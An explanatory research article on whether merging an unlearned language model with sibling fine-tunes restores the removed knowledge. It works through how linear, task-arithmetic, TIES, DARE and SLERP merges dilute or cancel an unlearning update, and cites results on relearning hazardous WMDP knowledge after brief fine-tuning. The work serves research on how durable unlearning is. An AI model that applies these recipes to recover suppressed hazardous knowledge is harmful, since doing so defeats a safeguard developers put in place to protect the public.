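# Does merging an unlearned language model with other fine-tunes bring back the removed knowledge?

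## What are an unlearned checkpoint, a sibling fine-tune and a merge?

A large language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the predictions. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which gives it general ability and most of its factual knowledge. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples, which shifts the weights a little to fit those examples.

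Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can teach a model a lot. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on these 4,000 pairs. Before fine-tuning, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. After five passes through the data, it rose to 0.98.

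Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and only let customers send in questions. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Google with Gemma. This is called an open-weight release. Anyone can then fine-tune the weights and put the new version online, so a popular release soon has many descendants.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

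Developers sometimes need to remove something a language model has learned. A person may ask for the deletion of their data under European privacy law, a publisher may object to a book in the training text, or the developer may decide that the model should not be able to help with dangerous pathogens. The clean solution is to delete the text from the training data and train again from scratch, but this usually costs too much. Machine unlearning instead changes the trained model's weights just enough that the model behaves as though it had never seen the text. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as bringing the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

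Unlearning requires two collections of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set represents everything on which the model should perform as well as before. The original model is the model before unlearning. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and the unlearned checkpoint is the one that unlearning produces.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set, so that text becomes less and less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that this tends to reduce the model's output to gibberish because the updates stay just as strong after the model has stopped producing the unwanted answer, so the weights keep drifting. To counter this, gradient difference also trains the model normally on the retain set while it ascends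 on the forget set.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts techniques that teach a model to prefer one answer over another. It treats every forget-set answer as the rejected one and supplies no preferred answer. The loss for each answer is (2/β) log(1 + (π/π0)^β), where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π0 is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Once π is far below π0, the loss is almost flat and each update changes the model less, which is why the model collapses exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

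Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's hidden representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. RMU trains a few layers so that the representations of forget-set text at a chosen layer end up near a fixed random vector. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of retain-set text close to their original values.

Ren and colleagues also list methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as filtering prompts or blocking certain words in the output. These methods don't affect merging, but a merged model will lack them unless its builder adds them back.

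### How researchers test for forgetting

Maini and colleagues test unlearning on 200 invented authors, whom no model can have read about anywhere else. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. For each question in the forget set, they compute the probability the model gives to some wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one, and they compare the resulting distribution with that of a model that never saw those authors. Forget quality is the p-value of this comparison, so a high value means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models. Model utility combines performance on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. With only two authors to forget, none of the four methods they tried raised forget quality above the customary 0.05. On the larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality, but they had become unusable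 by then.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still continue a passage word for word or answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data. For the developer, it also checks whether the model remains useful and whether the method can handle large forget sets and successive deletion requests. Of the eight methods tested on seven-billion-weight models, most suppressed the passages and the answers to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about whether the text had been in the training data.

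*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced about four thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biosecurity questions before unlearning and 29.3% after Li and colleagues applied CUT, an unlearning method that, like RMU, acts on hidden representations. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

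Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that experimenters on TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune the forget set into a model and then try to remove it, whereas the knowledge tested by WMDP is already there from pretraining. An ordinary fine-tune of Llama-2 downloaded from the internet was never trained on TOFU's invented authors, so merging it into a TOFU checkpoint would add no knowledge of them. With WMDP, nearly any fine-tune of the same release should still hold what the unlearned checkpoint has lost, unless its own training damaged that knowledge.

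### Why people merge models

Merging combines the weights of several models, number by number, into one set of weights. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes it as working directly in weight space, with no additional training data and little or no optimization. Suppose one group has fine-tuned a release to be good at mathematics and another has fine-tuned the same release to speak Japanese. A hobbyist who wants both skills could run both models on every question, or collect the training data and start a new fine-tune. A merge requires neither, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that toolkits such as MergeKit let people without much expertise merge models, and that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of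 open-weight models.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch generally produces only noise. One reason is that the hidden units within a layer have no fixed order. If the units are reordered and their connections are reordered to match, the network computes exactly the same function, so a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained separately will have put similar features in different positions, so averaging them combines unrelated weights. Models fine-tuned from the same weights inherit the same arrangement, so the weight in a given position does much the same job in all of them.

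Fine-tunes of a common starting point also stay close together in weight space. Song and Zheng report that along the straight line between two such models, where their weights are mixed in changing proportions, the error usually stays about as low as at the ends. This property is known as linear mode connectivity. They also give a bound under which the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two parents by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. An unlearning method that changes the weights only slightly therefore produces a checkpoint that should merge well, at least in terms of general ability.

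Forgetting is not protected in the same way. The formal condition requires every point on the path to do at least as well as the worse of its two ends, within a small tolerance. The unlearned checkpoint does badly on the forget set by design, so the condition permits any result there from full ignorance to full recall. Because a model's output probabilities change continuously with its weights, a path from the unlearned checkpoint to a model with the knowledge intact must cross from ignorance to recall somewhere. The merge weight, the number that multiplies each model's weights in the merge, determines which side of that crossing the merged model is on.

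### The question in symbols

Let θ0 stand for the weights of the original model and θu for those of the unlearned checkpoint. A task vector is what remains when one subtracts the weights a model started from from the weights it ended with, and the task vector of the unlearned checkpoint is the unlearning update:

τu = θu − θ0

A sibling fine-tune is another model fine-tuned from the same original model, but without the unlearning step. Sibling number i has weights θi and task vector τi = θi − θ0. In one unlearning method that Ren and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the original model on the forget set and subtracts a multiple of the resulting task vector from θ0.

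A simple merge yields θ0 + c·τu plus some contribution from the siblings' task vectors, where c is the unlearning coefficient. The merged model keeps all of the unlearning update at c = 1 and none of it at c = 0. The common merging rules (linear interpolation, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP) affect the unlearning update differently.

One parent carries the unlearning update, while every other parent still has the knowledge that the update was meant to remove. The question is whether the merged model regains that knowledge. The person merging the models may have no interest in it, and may have picked the unlearned checkpoint because it was a good model. A merge is a later update to the unlearned model, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that evaluations do not yet establish that removal lasts through later updates.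 They call for tests of whether the influence of the removed data returns.

An answer needs a measure. Give the same test of the forgotten knowledge to the original model, the unlearned checkpoint and the merged model, and compute

recovered fraction = (merged score − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Suppose the original model scores 60%, the unlearned checkpoint 30% and the merged model 50%. The merge has recovered 20 of the 30 lost points, so the recovered fraction is two thirds. The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For instance, it can exceed 1 when a sibling was trained on the same subject. A low value may also reflect general damage from the merge, so the fraction means little without a test of general ability.

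How much knowledge a checkpoint appears to retain also depends on the test. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues measured near-chance multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP after both unlearning methods, 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU. When the models had to write out their answers, 2% of answers contained the correct content after NPO and 16% after RMU, against 70% for the original model. Two checkpoints can therefore score about the same on one test and differently on another, and the fraction of knowledge recovered after a merge could also vary with the test.

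### Suppressed or deleted

How easily the knowledge returns depends on what unlearning did to it. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from the weights, such as gradient ascent and NPO, from methods meant only to keep it out of the output, such as RMU. They doubt that the first group succeeds. No theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything, and they cite an experiment in which a model that had unlearned TOFU authors answered the full question incorrectly but a fragment of it correctly.

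However, when Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right WMDP answers from the hidden representations of their unlearned models, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that elicit the answer succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. The search covered only one question from each of two subjects, though, and simple classifiers can miss knowledge that is represented in a more complex way. These results make it less likely that the knowledge is only superficially hidden, but they do not show that it is gone from the weights.

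If the weights of θu still encode a fact and the unlearning update only blocks it from reaching the output, weakening the update brings the fact back, and a slight weakening may be enough. If the update overwrote the encoding, the knowledge has to come from other weights. A merge that shrinks the update supplies them, because θ0 + c·τu = c·θu + (1 − c)·θ0, so shrinking the update is the same as mixing in the original model θ0, which still holds the knowledge. Deleting the knowledge from θu would therefore make it harder to restore by merging, since more of the original weights would have to return before the answers did, but not impossible.

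## What does each merging rule do to the unlearning update?

For most merging rules, anyone who has the recipe can calculate the unlearning coefficient c before testing the merged model. Finding out whether a model that keeps half of its unlearning update still forgets requires experiments.

### Linear merging

Linear merging takes a weighted average of the parents' weights. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, describe it as the simplest method and the foundation of most others. Give the unlearned checkpoint the merge weight wu and sibling number i the merge weight wi, and let all the merge weights add up to 1. Every parent consists of θ0 plus its own task vector, so the average is

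wu·θu + Σ wi·θi = θ0 + wu·τu + Σ wi·τi

Averaging preserves θ0 because all the parents share it, but scales each task vector by its parent's merge weight. The unlearning update therefore has coefficient wu, which is 1/2 in an even merge of two models and 1/N in an even merge of N. This dilution doesn't depend on the siblings' subject, so a sibling fine-tuned on poetry shrinks the unlearning update as much as one fine-tuned on biology.

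Six made-up weights can serve as an example for every rule. The numbers are much larger than real changes to a model's weights, to keep them readable. Suppose that unlearning changed the six weights by τu and that a sibling's fine-tuning changed them by τs:

τu = (0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0, −0.02, 0.01)

τs = (−0.10, 0.05, 0, 0.08, −0.04, 0.02)

A half-and-half linear merge changes the original weights by

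(−0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.04, −0.03, 0.015)

Only unlearning changed the third weight, so the merge halves that change, from 0.03 to 0.015. Unlearning raised the first weight by 0.02 while fine-tuning lowered it by 0.10, so the merged weight ends up 0.04 below its original value, on the opposite side from the unlearned checkpoint. A sibling can therefore oppose the unlearning update as well as dilute it. The multiple of τu that comes closest to τs measures this opposition. Here it is −0.79, so the merged model lies only 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.79, or about a tenth, of the way along the unlearning direction. With six weights, such opposition can easily arise by chance. Two unrelated task vectors with billions of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the multiple is close to zero. It could still be far from zero if the sibling's training strengthened the knowledge that unlearning weakened.

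According to the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, merge weights in a linear merge are relative by default. The program divides them by their sum, so giving two models a weight of 1 each produces a half-and-half merge. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* reproduces the two lines of code that do this. If the user turns normalization off and leaves both weights at 1, the sum contains 2·θ0, and the result is unlikely to work as a language model. Baidu's machine-learning framework, PaddlePaddle, also has a merging tool, which merges linearly by default.

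A single recipe can also produce different coefficients in different layers. Goddard and colleagues explain that users can set merge weights for particular components or vary them gradually from layer to layer. This matters for methods such as RMU, which edit only a few layers. Suppose the edits are in layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model, and the unlearned checkpoint's merge weight falls evenly from 0.9 in the first layer to 0.1 in the last. The average merge weight is 0.5, but the edited layers keep about three quarters of the unlearning update. If the merge weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, they keep only about a quarter.

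### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic operates on the task vectors directly. It subtracts θ0 from each parent, adds the differences together, multiplies the sum by a factor λ and adds the result back to θ0. In the notation used here, the formula that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) give in *Language Models are Super Mario* is

θ0 + λ·(τu + Σ τi)

The merge scales the unlearning update by λ, however many other fine-tunes it includes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, also give each model its own factor αi, which makes the coefficient on the unlearning update λ·αu. They merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of the same Llama or Qwen release with every factor set to 1. An unlearned checkpoint among those twelve would have kept its full update, but the eleven other task vectors would also have been added at full strength,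 including any part of them that counteracts the unlearning.

When the factors add up to 1, task arithmetic and linear merging give exactly the same model, so the name of the method in a recipe does not determine the coefficient. Arcee lists the same parameters for both methods, including the normalization option. If two models each have a weight of 1, each keeps its whole task vector with normalization off and half of it with normalization on.

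Hitit and colleagues also describe using a negative factor to remove an ability. One unlearning method uses this idea by subtracting a task vector τf learned from the forget set, so that τu = −μ·τf for some positive μ. Merging can directly undo this kind of unlearning. If μ is 1 and the sibling learned the forget set in the same way, its task vector is τf, and an even merge adds half of τf to minus half of τf, which gives θ0. No real sibling would match exactly, but a partial match would cancel part of the update.

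Model Stock, another method available in MergeKit, deliberately moves the average back toward the original model. Hitit and colleagues give its formula as t·θavg + (1 − t)·θ0, where θavg is the average of the N fine-tuned parents and t depends on the average angle φ between them. Each task vector ends up multiplied by

t/N = cos φ / (1 + (N − 1)·cos φ)

Model Stock scales each parent's task vector by 1/N only if all the task vectors point the same way. With two parents whose task vectors are 80 degrees apart, the factor is about 0.15, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. Hitit and colleagues found that Model Stock left the merged weights very close to those of the base model. If one of the parents were an unlearned checkpoint, most of its unlearning update would be lost.

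### SLERP

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line. It treats each model's weights as one long vector and measures the angle Ω between the two. For a mixing value t between 0 and 1, the merged model is s0·θa + s1·θb, with

s0 = sin((1 − t)·Ω) / sin Ω

s1 = sin(t·Ω) / sin Ω

When Ω is small, the sine of each angle is almost equal to the angle, so s0 is close to 1 − t and s1 is close to t, the weights of a linear merge. At the midpoint, both equal 1/(2·cos(Ω/2)). If two models differ by a tenth of the length of their weight vectors, Ω is about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, and each merge weight is 0.5006 instead of 0.5. The two weights add up to 1.0013, so SLERP also enlarges θ0 slightly, but too little to matter here. Fine-tunes of a common original are usually close enough for this approximation. Yu and colleagues found that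 instruction fine-tuning typically changes individual weights by no more than 0.002.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that SLERP's curved path often avoids a rise in loss along the straight path. For two close fine-tunes, the paths are nearly the same. When they merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the SLERP and linear merges scored within half a percentage point of each other on all six benchmarks. SLERP should therefore dilute an unlearning update by almost the same amount as linear merging, although Goddard and colleagues did not test forgetting.

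According to Arcee's documentation, the user must designate one of the two models as base_model, and t = 0 returns that model unchanged. The unlearning coefficient is about 1 − t if the unlearned checkpoint is the base and about t if it is the other model. Misreading which model is the base can therefore turn a coefficient of 0.3 into 0.7.

The approximation no longer holds when the arc runs between task vectors instead of whole models, because task vectors can point in quite different directions. A later list of methods in Arcee's *mergekit* includes NuSLERP, which can merge this way, and *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges* presents four published merges that average task vectors spherically with a version for more than two models. With the two-model formula above, an even merge multiplies each of two perpendicular task vectors by 0.71, instead of the 0.5 in a linear merge. In the six-weight example,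 the angle between τu and τs is about 104 degrees, and the factor is 0.81. The merge keeps more of the unlearning than a linear merge would, but also more of whatever in the sibling's update counteracts it.

### TIES

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Unlike the rules above, it can treat each weight differently, so no single coefficient describes its effect on the unlearning update.

This rule first trims each task vector, keeping the entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. Each task vector has its own cutoff, so a small unlearning update keeps the same share of its entries as a large sibling update, even if all of the sibling's changes are larger. Hitit and colleagues trim within each layer and keep the top 10%. How much of the update this preserves depends on how unequal the entries are. If they followed a bell curve, the largest half would account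 for 93% of the update's squared length and the largest tenth for about 44%.

With half of the entries kept, the six-weight example becomes

trimmed τu = (0.02, 0, 0.03, 0, −0.02, 0)

trimmed τs = (−0.10, 0.05, 0, 0.08, 0, 0)

TIES then adds up the surviving entries for each weight and discards every entry whose sign is opposite to the total's. At the first weight, the total of 0.02 and −0.10 is negative, so TIES discards the unlearning change of 0.02. Smaller changes from several siblings can together have the same effect, since two changes of −0.015 also outweigh one of 0.02.

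Finally, TIES averages what remains at each weight, counting only the models that still have an entry there. It multiplies the average by λ and adds it to θ0. At λ = 1, the example gives

(−0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08, −0.02, 0)

TIES keeps the unlearning changes to the third and fifth weights at full strength, because the sibling has no entry left at either. Linear merging halved the change to the third. However, TIES also keeps the sibling's changes at full strength. At the first weight, the TIES result is 0.12 away from the unlearned checkpoint, while the linear result is 0.06 away. A TIES merge may therefore contain some of the unlearning update intact, along with full-strength sibling changes that work against it.

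How often an unlearning change falls on a weight that no sibling also changes depends on how many entries survive trimming and how many siblings are merged. If the surviving entries fell in unrelated places and each model kept 10%, then 90% of the surviving unlearning entries would have no competing entry with one sibling, and 59% would have none with five. If each model kept half of its entries, these figures would be 50% and 3%.

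Real updates may overlap more than this. NVIDIA's introduction suggests that fine-tuning for similar tasks can alter the same parts of the weight matrices. But *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* reports that different tasks mostly use separate sets of weights. Its method recovered more than 99% of single-task accuracy by selecting the right weights from a merged task vector. The paper also proposes Consensus Merging, which removes weights that matter to only one task because they can harm the combined model. If the unlearning update depended on such weights, Consensus Merging would delete the changes that TIES preserves.

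The effect of TIES also depends on its implementation. Hitit and colleagues write its last step as a division by the total number of models, including those with no entry at that weight. If only the unlearned model has an entry at a weight, a merge of n models therefore keeps only λ/n of the unlearning change there. They used λ = 0.1, so a two-model merge keeps 5% of the surviving changes and none of the others. Their TIES merges scored about the same as the base model on ordinary benchmarks. Under these settings, an unlearned checkpoint would contribute very little to the merged weights, which would lie close to θ0.

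### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) modifies task vectors before another rule combines them. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, it removes about 90% of the weight changes and makes the rest ten times larger.

Each entry τ of the task vector becomes τ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still τ. Yu and colleagues extend this to the output of a layer. A linear layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if the expected weights stay the same, so does the expected output. Without dividing by 1 − p, the expected change in the output would be only 1 − p times as large.

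The proof concerns the average over random draws, but a builder normally publishes a single draw. The variance of an entry after DARE is τ²·p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the standard deviation equals the size of the entry, and at p = 0.9 it is three times that size. A layer adds up thousands of products, so much of this randomness cancels in its output. Yu and colleagues found they could drop 90% of the update entries in fine-tuned models, and up to 99% in models with 70 billion weights, with little effect on performance. They tested skills that fine-tuning had added or improved, such as mathematics and writing code. These results don't show whether an unlearning update is more or less fragile.

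The DARE paper also reports that the method stops working when the changes to a model's weights are too large. Continued pretraining, in which a developer keeps training a model on large amounts of text, can push the changes to around 0.03, which is large enough for DARE to fail. An aggressive unlearning method that made similarly large changes could run into the same problem.

In the example with p = 0.5, suppose DARE keeps the first, third and sixth entries of the unlearning update and the other three entries of the sibling's. It doubles them all, and a half-and-half merge gives

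(0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08, −0.04, 0.01)

The doubling and the halving cancel, so each unlearning change that DARE kept appears at its original size, and the others are gone. If DARE happened to keep the opposite entries in both models, the merged change would be

(−0.10, −0.01, 0, 0, −0.02, 0.02)

The average of these two results equals the linear result, (−0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.04, −0.03, 0.015). DARE therefore doesn't change the expected unlearning coefficient set by the merging rule, which is λ for task arithmetic and 1/N for an even average of N models. If that coefficient is c, a single draw multiplies each unlearning change by c/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and removes it otherwise.

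MergeKit's dare_ties method applies the sign election of TIES after DARE's random dropping, so chance can decide which sign wins. At the first weight in the example, plain TIES always discards the unlearning change because the sibling's is larger. With dare_ties and p = 0.5, there is a one-in-four chance that DARE drops the sibling's change and keeps the unlearning change, which then survives at twice its size. MergeKit's density setting is the proportion of entries to keep, so a density of 0.53 corresponds to p = 0.47.

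### Which model is the reference?

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE subtract a reference model from each parent. The calculations above use θ0 as the reference, but a user can choose another model. Arcee's current documentation lists `base_model` as required for these methods, but the setting has no effect on linear merging. A user may reasonably take "base model" to mean the model they want to improve.

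Merge Crew, a group that shares merging recipes on Hugging Face, gives an example that uses DARE with TIES to add NorskGPT-Mistral-7b, with a weight of 0.6, to a base community model called BeagleCatMunin. If the base were an unlearned checkpoint and the program did not normalize the weight, the merged model would keep 0.4 of the unlearning update on average, because the recipe adds 0.6 times a difference that contains −τu.

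The general formula for task arithmetic with the unlearned checkpoint as the reference and n siblings is

θu + λ·Σ (θi − θu) = θ0 + (1 − n·λ)·τu + λ·Σ τi

With λ = 1, the unlearning coefficient is 1 − n. For one sibling it is zero, and the merged model is that sibling, since θu + (θ1 − θu) = θ1. For two siblings it is −1, so the merge subtracts the unlearning update from θ0. If the developer unlearned by gradient ascent on the forget set, subtracting the update would resemble further training on that set. The merged model could then recall more than the original did, or the large change might damage it. With λ = 1/(n + 1), the result is the same as an even linear merge.

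TIES reduces this effect because trimming leaves part of the reference model untouched. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) used this set-up, adding a language model to a vision-language base model with MergeKit's TIES. There was only one task vector, so the sign election had no effect and only the trimming and merging steps mattered.

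Applying the same set-up to the six weights, with θu as the base and the sibling as the other model, gives a difference of

τs − τu = (−0.12, 0.06, −0.03, 0.08, −0.02, 0.01)

TIES keeps the three largest entries, at the first, second and fourth weights, so those weights take the sibling's values. The other weights stay at the unlearned checkpoint's values. Relative to θ0, the result is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08, −0.02, 0.01). Three of the five unlearning changes survive in full, whereas task arithmetic with the same settings would have removed all five. Keeping fewer entries would preserve more of the unlearned checkpoint.

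If the other model is the original θ0 rather than a sibling, the difference is −τu. TIES keeps the largest entries of this difference, which restores the weights that unlearning changed most.

When two siblings are merged with the unlearned checkpoint as the base, both of their differences from the base equal minus the unlearning change at any weight that only unlearning changed. The differences have the same sign, so the election cannot remove them. If they survive trimming, the original version of TIES averages them, which restores the weight's original value. This removes the unlearning at that weight but avoids the reversal that occurs in task arithmetic.

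The reference can also be an ancestor of θ0. Suppose a developer turned a pretrained model into a chat model, θ0, and then unlearned something from it. If a builder subtracts the pretrained model, the task vectors include the chat training as well as the unlearning. An even linear merge is unaffected because it uses no reference. TIES, however, chooses which entries to keep by the size of the combined change. If chat training changed the weights much more than unlearning did, it would mostly determine which entries TIES kept. Where TIES discarded entries, the merged model would return to the pretrained values and lose both changes.

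### Siblings that descend from the unlearned checkpoint

Not every fine-tune of an unlearned model's family still has the knowledge. Some people may download the unlearned checkpoint and fine-tune that. Their models have weights θ0 + τu + σi, where σi is the change from their own training. A linear merge of such models gives

Σ wi·(θ0 + τu + σi) = θ0 + τu + Σ wi·σi

When every parent descends from the unlearned checkpoint, each contains τu, so averaging preserves it just as it preserves θ0. When only some do, the merge scales τu by their total merge weight. An even merge of two descendants and two ordinary siblings therefore keeps half of τu, even if the unlearned checkpoint itself is not among the parents.

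Task arithmetic can multiply the unlearning update when several parents descend from the unlearned model. With θ0 as the reference and λ = 1, it adds τu once for each descendant, so three descendants give a coefficient of 3. That could cause more forgetting than the developer intended, or damage the model. Using θu as the reference instead keeps the coefficient at 1 if all the parents are descendants.

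With θ0 as the reference, the descendants' copies of τu have the same sign, so TIES adds their magnitudes when it elects a sign. At the first weight of the example, the sibling's −0.10 outweighs one unlearning change of 0.02, but six descendants with that change would total 0.12 and outweigh the sibling. TIES then averages the six changes, so the merged change is 0.02 rather than 0.12. These calculations assume that each descendant's own fine-tuning, σi, left the unlearning intact, which may not be true.

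If a developer has published only the unlearned checkpoint, every fine-tune of it starts from weights that already contain τu, and merging those fine-tunes linearly with each other does not dilute it. Dilution requires a parent without the update, such as the original model or a fine-tune made before the unlearning.

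## How much of the unlearning update can be lost before the knowledge returns?

Researchers have altered unlearned models in ways such as fine-tuning them, rounding their weights or moving them back toward the original model, and then tested them again. These experiments didn't involve merging with another fine-tune, but they are the closest evidence on whether a model still forgets when its unlearning update is weakened.

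### How small the updates are

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured how far unlearning moves a model's weights by computing the length of τu, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. They made Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's invented authors. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU moved the weights by 0.28 to 1.31. A model trained without the forgotten authors was about 3 away from the original, so the four methods moved the weights roughly a tenth to two fifths as far.

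A distance of 1.3, spread evenly over a billion weights, is a change of about 0.00004 per weight. The original model and the one trained without the forgotten authors learned from nearly the same data, yet the distance between them is larger than the distance from the original to any of these unlearned checkpoints. A sibling fine-tuned on unrelated data would probably have a longer task vector than τu. That would matter most in a TIES merge, which keeps the sign of the larger change.

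Chen and colleagues also tested an existing method, selective pruning, and their own, forget-retain pruning (FRP). Both set selected weights to zero. FRP zeroes about 3% of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers, choosing those whose inputs are much more active on forget-set text than on retain-set text. Each method moved LLaMA-3.2-1B's weights by more than 110, roughly a hundred times as far as the other methods did.

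The table shows their results for unlearning 10% of the authors. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest word for word. It is close to 1 if the model needs almost none of the answer and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of it. Utility combines several scores on material that unlearning should leave intact. The last two columns give the extraction strength after one pass of fine-tuning the unlearned model on the retain set, or on the forget and retain sets together.

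| Method | Distance from original | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After fine-tuning on retain set | After fine-tuning on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.31 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.392 | 0.486 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.442 | 0.082 | 0.271 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.07 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.285 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 1.26 | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.701 |
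| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.121 |
| Trained without the forget set | 3.26 | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

The model trained without the forgotten authors hardly improves in either test, so one pass through the data is not enough to learn the answers from scratch. The unlearned models improve because their weights still contain some information about those authors.

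### What a little fine-tuning brings back

The same thing happens with knowledge from pretraining. Zephyr-7B answered 44.6% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. RMU moved its weights by only 4.7 and brought the score down to 27.0%, close to guessing, while MMLU slipped from 58.6% to 57.4%. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned this checkpoint for one pass on the retain set alone, and the score rose to 42.4%. The recovered fraction is

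(42.4 − 27.0) / (44.6 − 27.0) ≈ 88%

The same fine-tuning lowered the original model's score to 43.0%. Measured against that score, 96% of the lost knowledge came back. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RMU lowered the score less, from 58.3% to 47.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss.

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO moved Zephyr's weights between five and six times as far as RMU did, and the resulting models' cybersecurity scores stayed near 25% after fine-tuning. Their MMLU scores had also fallen to about 25%, which is what guessing gives, so their apparent resistance to relearning reflected a broad loss of knowledge.

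*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fragility in image classifiers. Unlearning particular training pictures lowered accuracy on them to around 50%, about what a classifier scores if it never saw them. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised accuracy to nearly 100%, while the classifier that had never seen the pictures stayed at 50%. This result is cleaner than the language results because the experimenters could train a classifier from scratch without the pictures and compare. It holds only for unusual pictures, because a classifier gets typical ones right even if it never saw them, so there is nothing to recover.

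Two checkpoints from the same method can differ a good deal, so knowing that a developer used RMU is not enough to predict how much knowledge a checkpoint will regain. The score of the RMU model in the table rose from 0.056 to 0.291 after fine-tuning on the retain set. Another RMU model from Chen and colleagues for the same task stayed at about 0.04 after the same fine-tuning, though fine-tuning on both sets raised its score to 0.461.

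### Gradual return or sudden return

The natural way to measure the effect of the unlearning update at half strength is to test models at points along the linear path from θ0 to θu, because fine-tuning doesn't measure it directly. A model's position on this path is its unlearning coefficient c.

The knowledge could return gradually or suddenly along this path. If it returns gradually, each tenth of the update that is lost restores about a tenth of the lost score, so a half-strength update restores about half. If it returns suddenly past a threshold, the model behaves much like θu on one side and much like θ0 on the other, and the result of an even merge depends on which side of the threshold one half falls. Raising the unlearned checkpoint's merge weight from 0.5 to 0.6 might then make almost no difference or remove almost all of the knowledge again.

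A simplified calculation shows why both shapes are plausible. Suppose a model is choosing between the right answer to a question and one wrong answer, and let m be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The model favors the right answer when m is positive. If the update is small, m changes roughly in proportion to the amount of the update present:

m(c) = m0 − c·d

Here m0 is the value of m for the original model and d is the total effect of unlearning. If m0 is 4, the original model gives the right answer a probability of 98%. If unlearning stops as soon as the wrong answer is somewhat ahead, at m = −1, d is 5 and the right answer's probability is 27%. The right answer takes the lead again once c falls below 4/5. At c = 1/2, m is 1.5 and the probability is back to 82%. If unlearning instead continues to m = −6, d is 10 and the right answer takes the lead again only once c falls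 below 4/10. At c = 1/2, its probability is then only 27%.

In this picture, each answer flips at a particular value of c, which depends on how deeply the developer unlearned. The score on a test with thousands of questions can still change gradually, because different answers flip at different values. If the developer stops unlearning early to protect the rest of the model, the flips happen close to c = 1, so mild dilution is enough to cause them. The proportionality is only approximate, and it is least reliable for large updates.

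RMU probably works differently, since it acts on hidden representations. For WMDP, Chen and colleagues used it to edit one weight matrix in each of layers 5 to 7. In layer 5, the edit's effect on the matrix's output is exactly proportional to c, because nothing earlier in the model has changed. Half the update therefore adds half the disturbance to the representation. Only a test can show whether the later layers can still use the knowledge despite that smaller disturbance.

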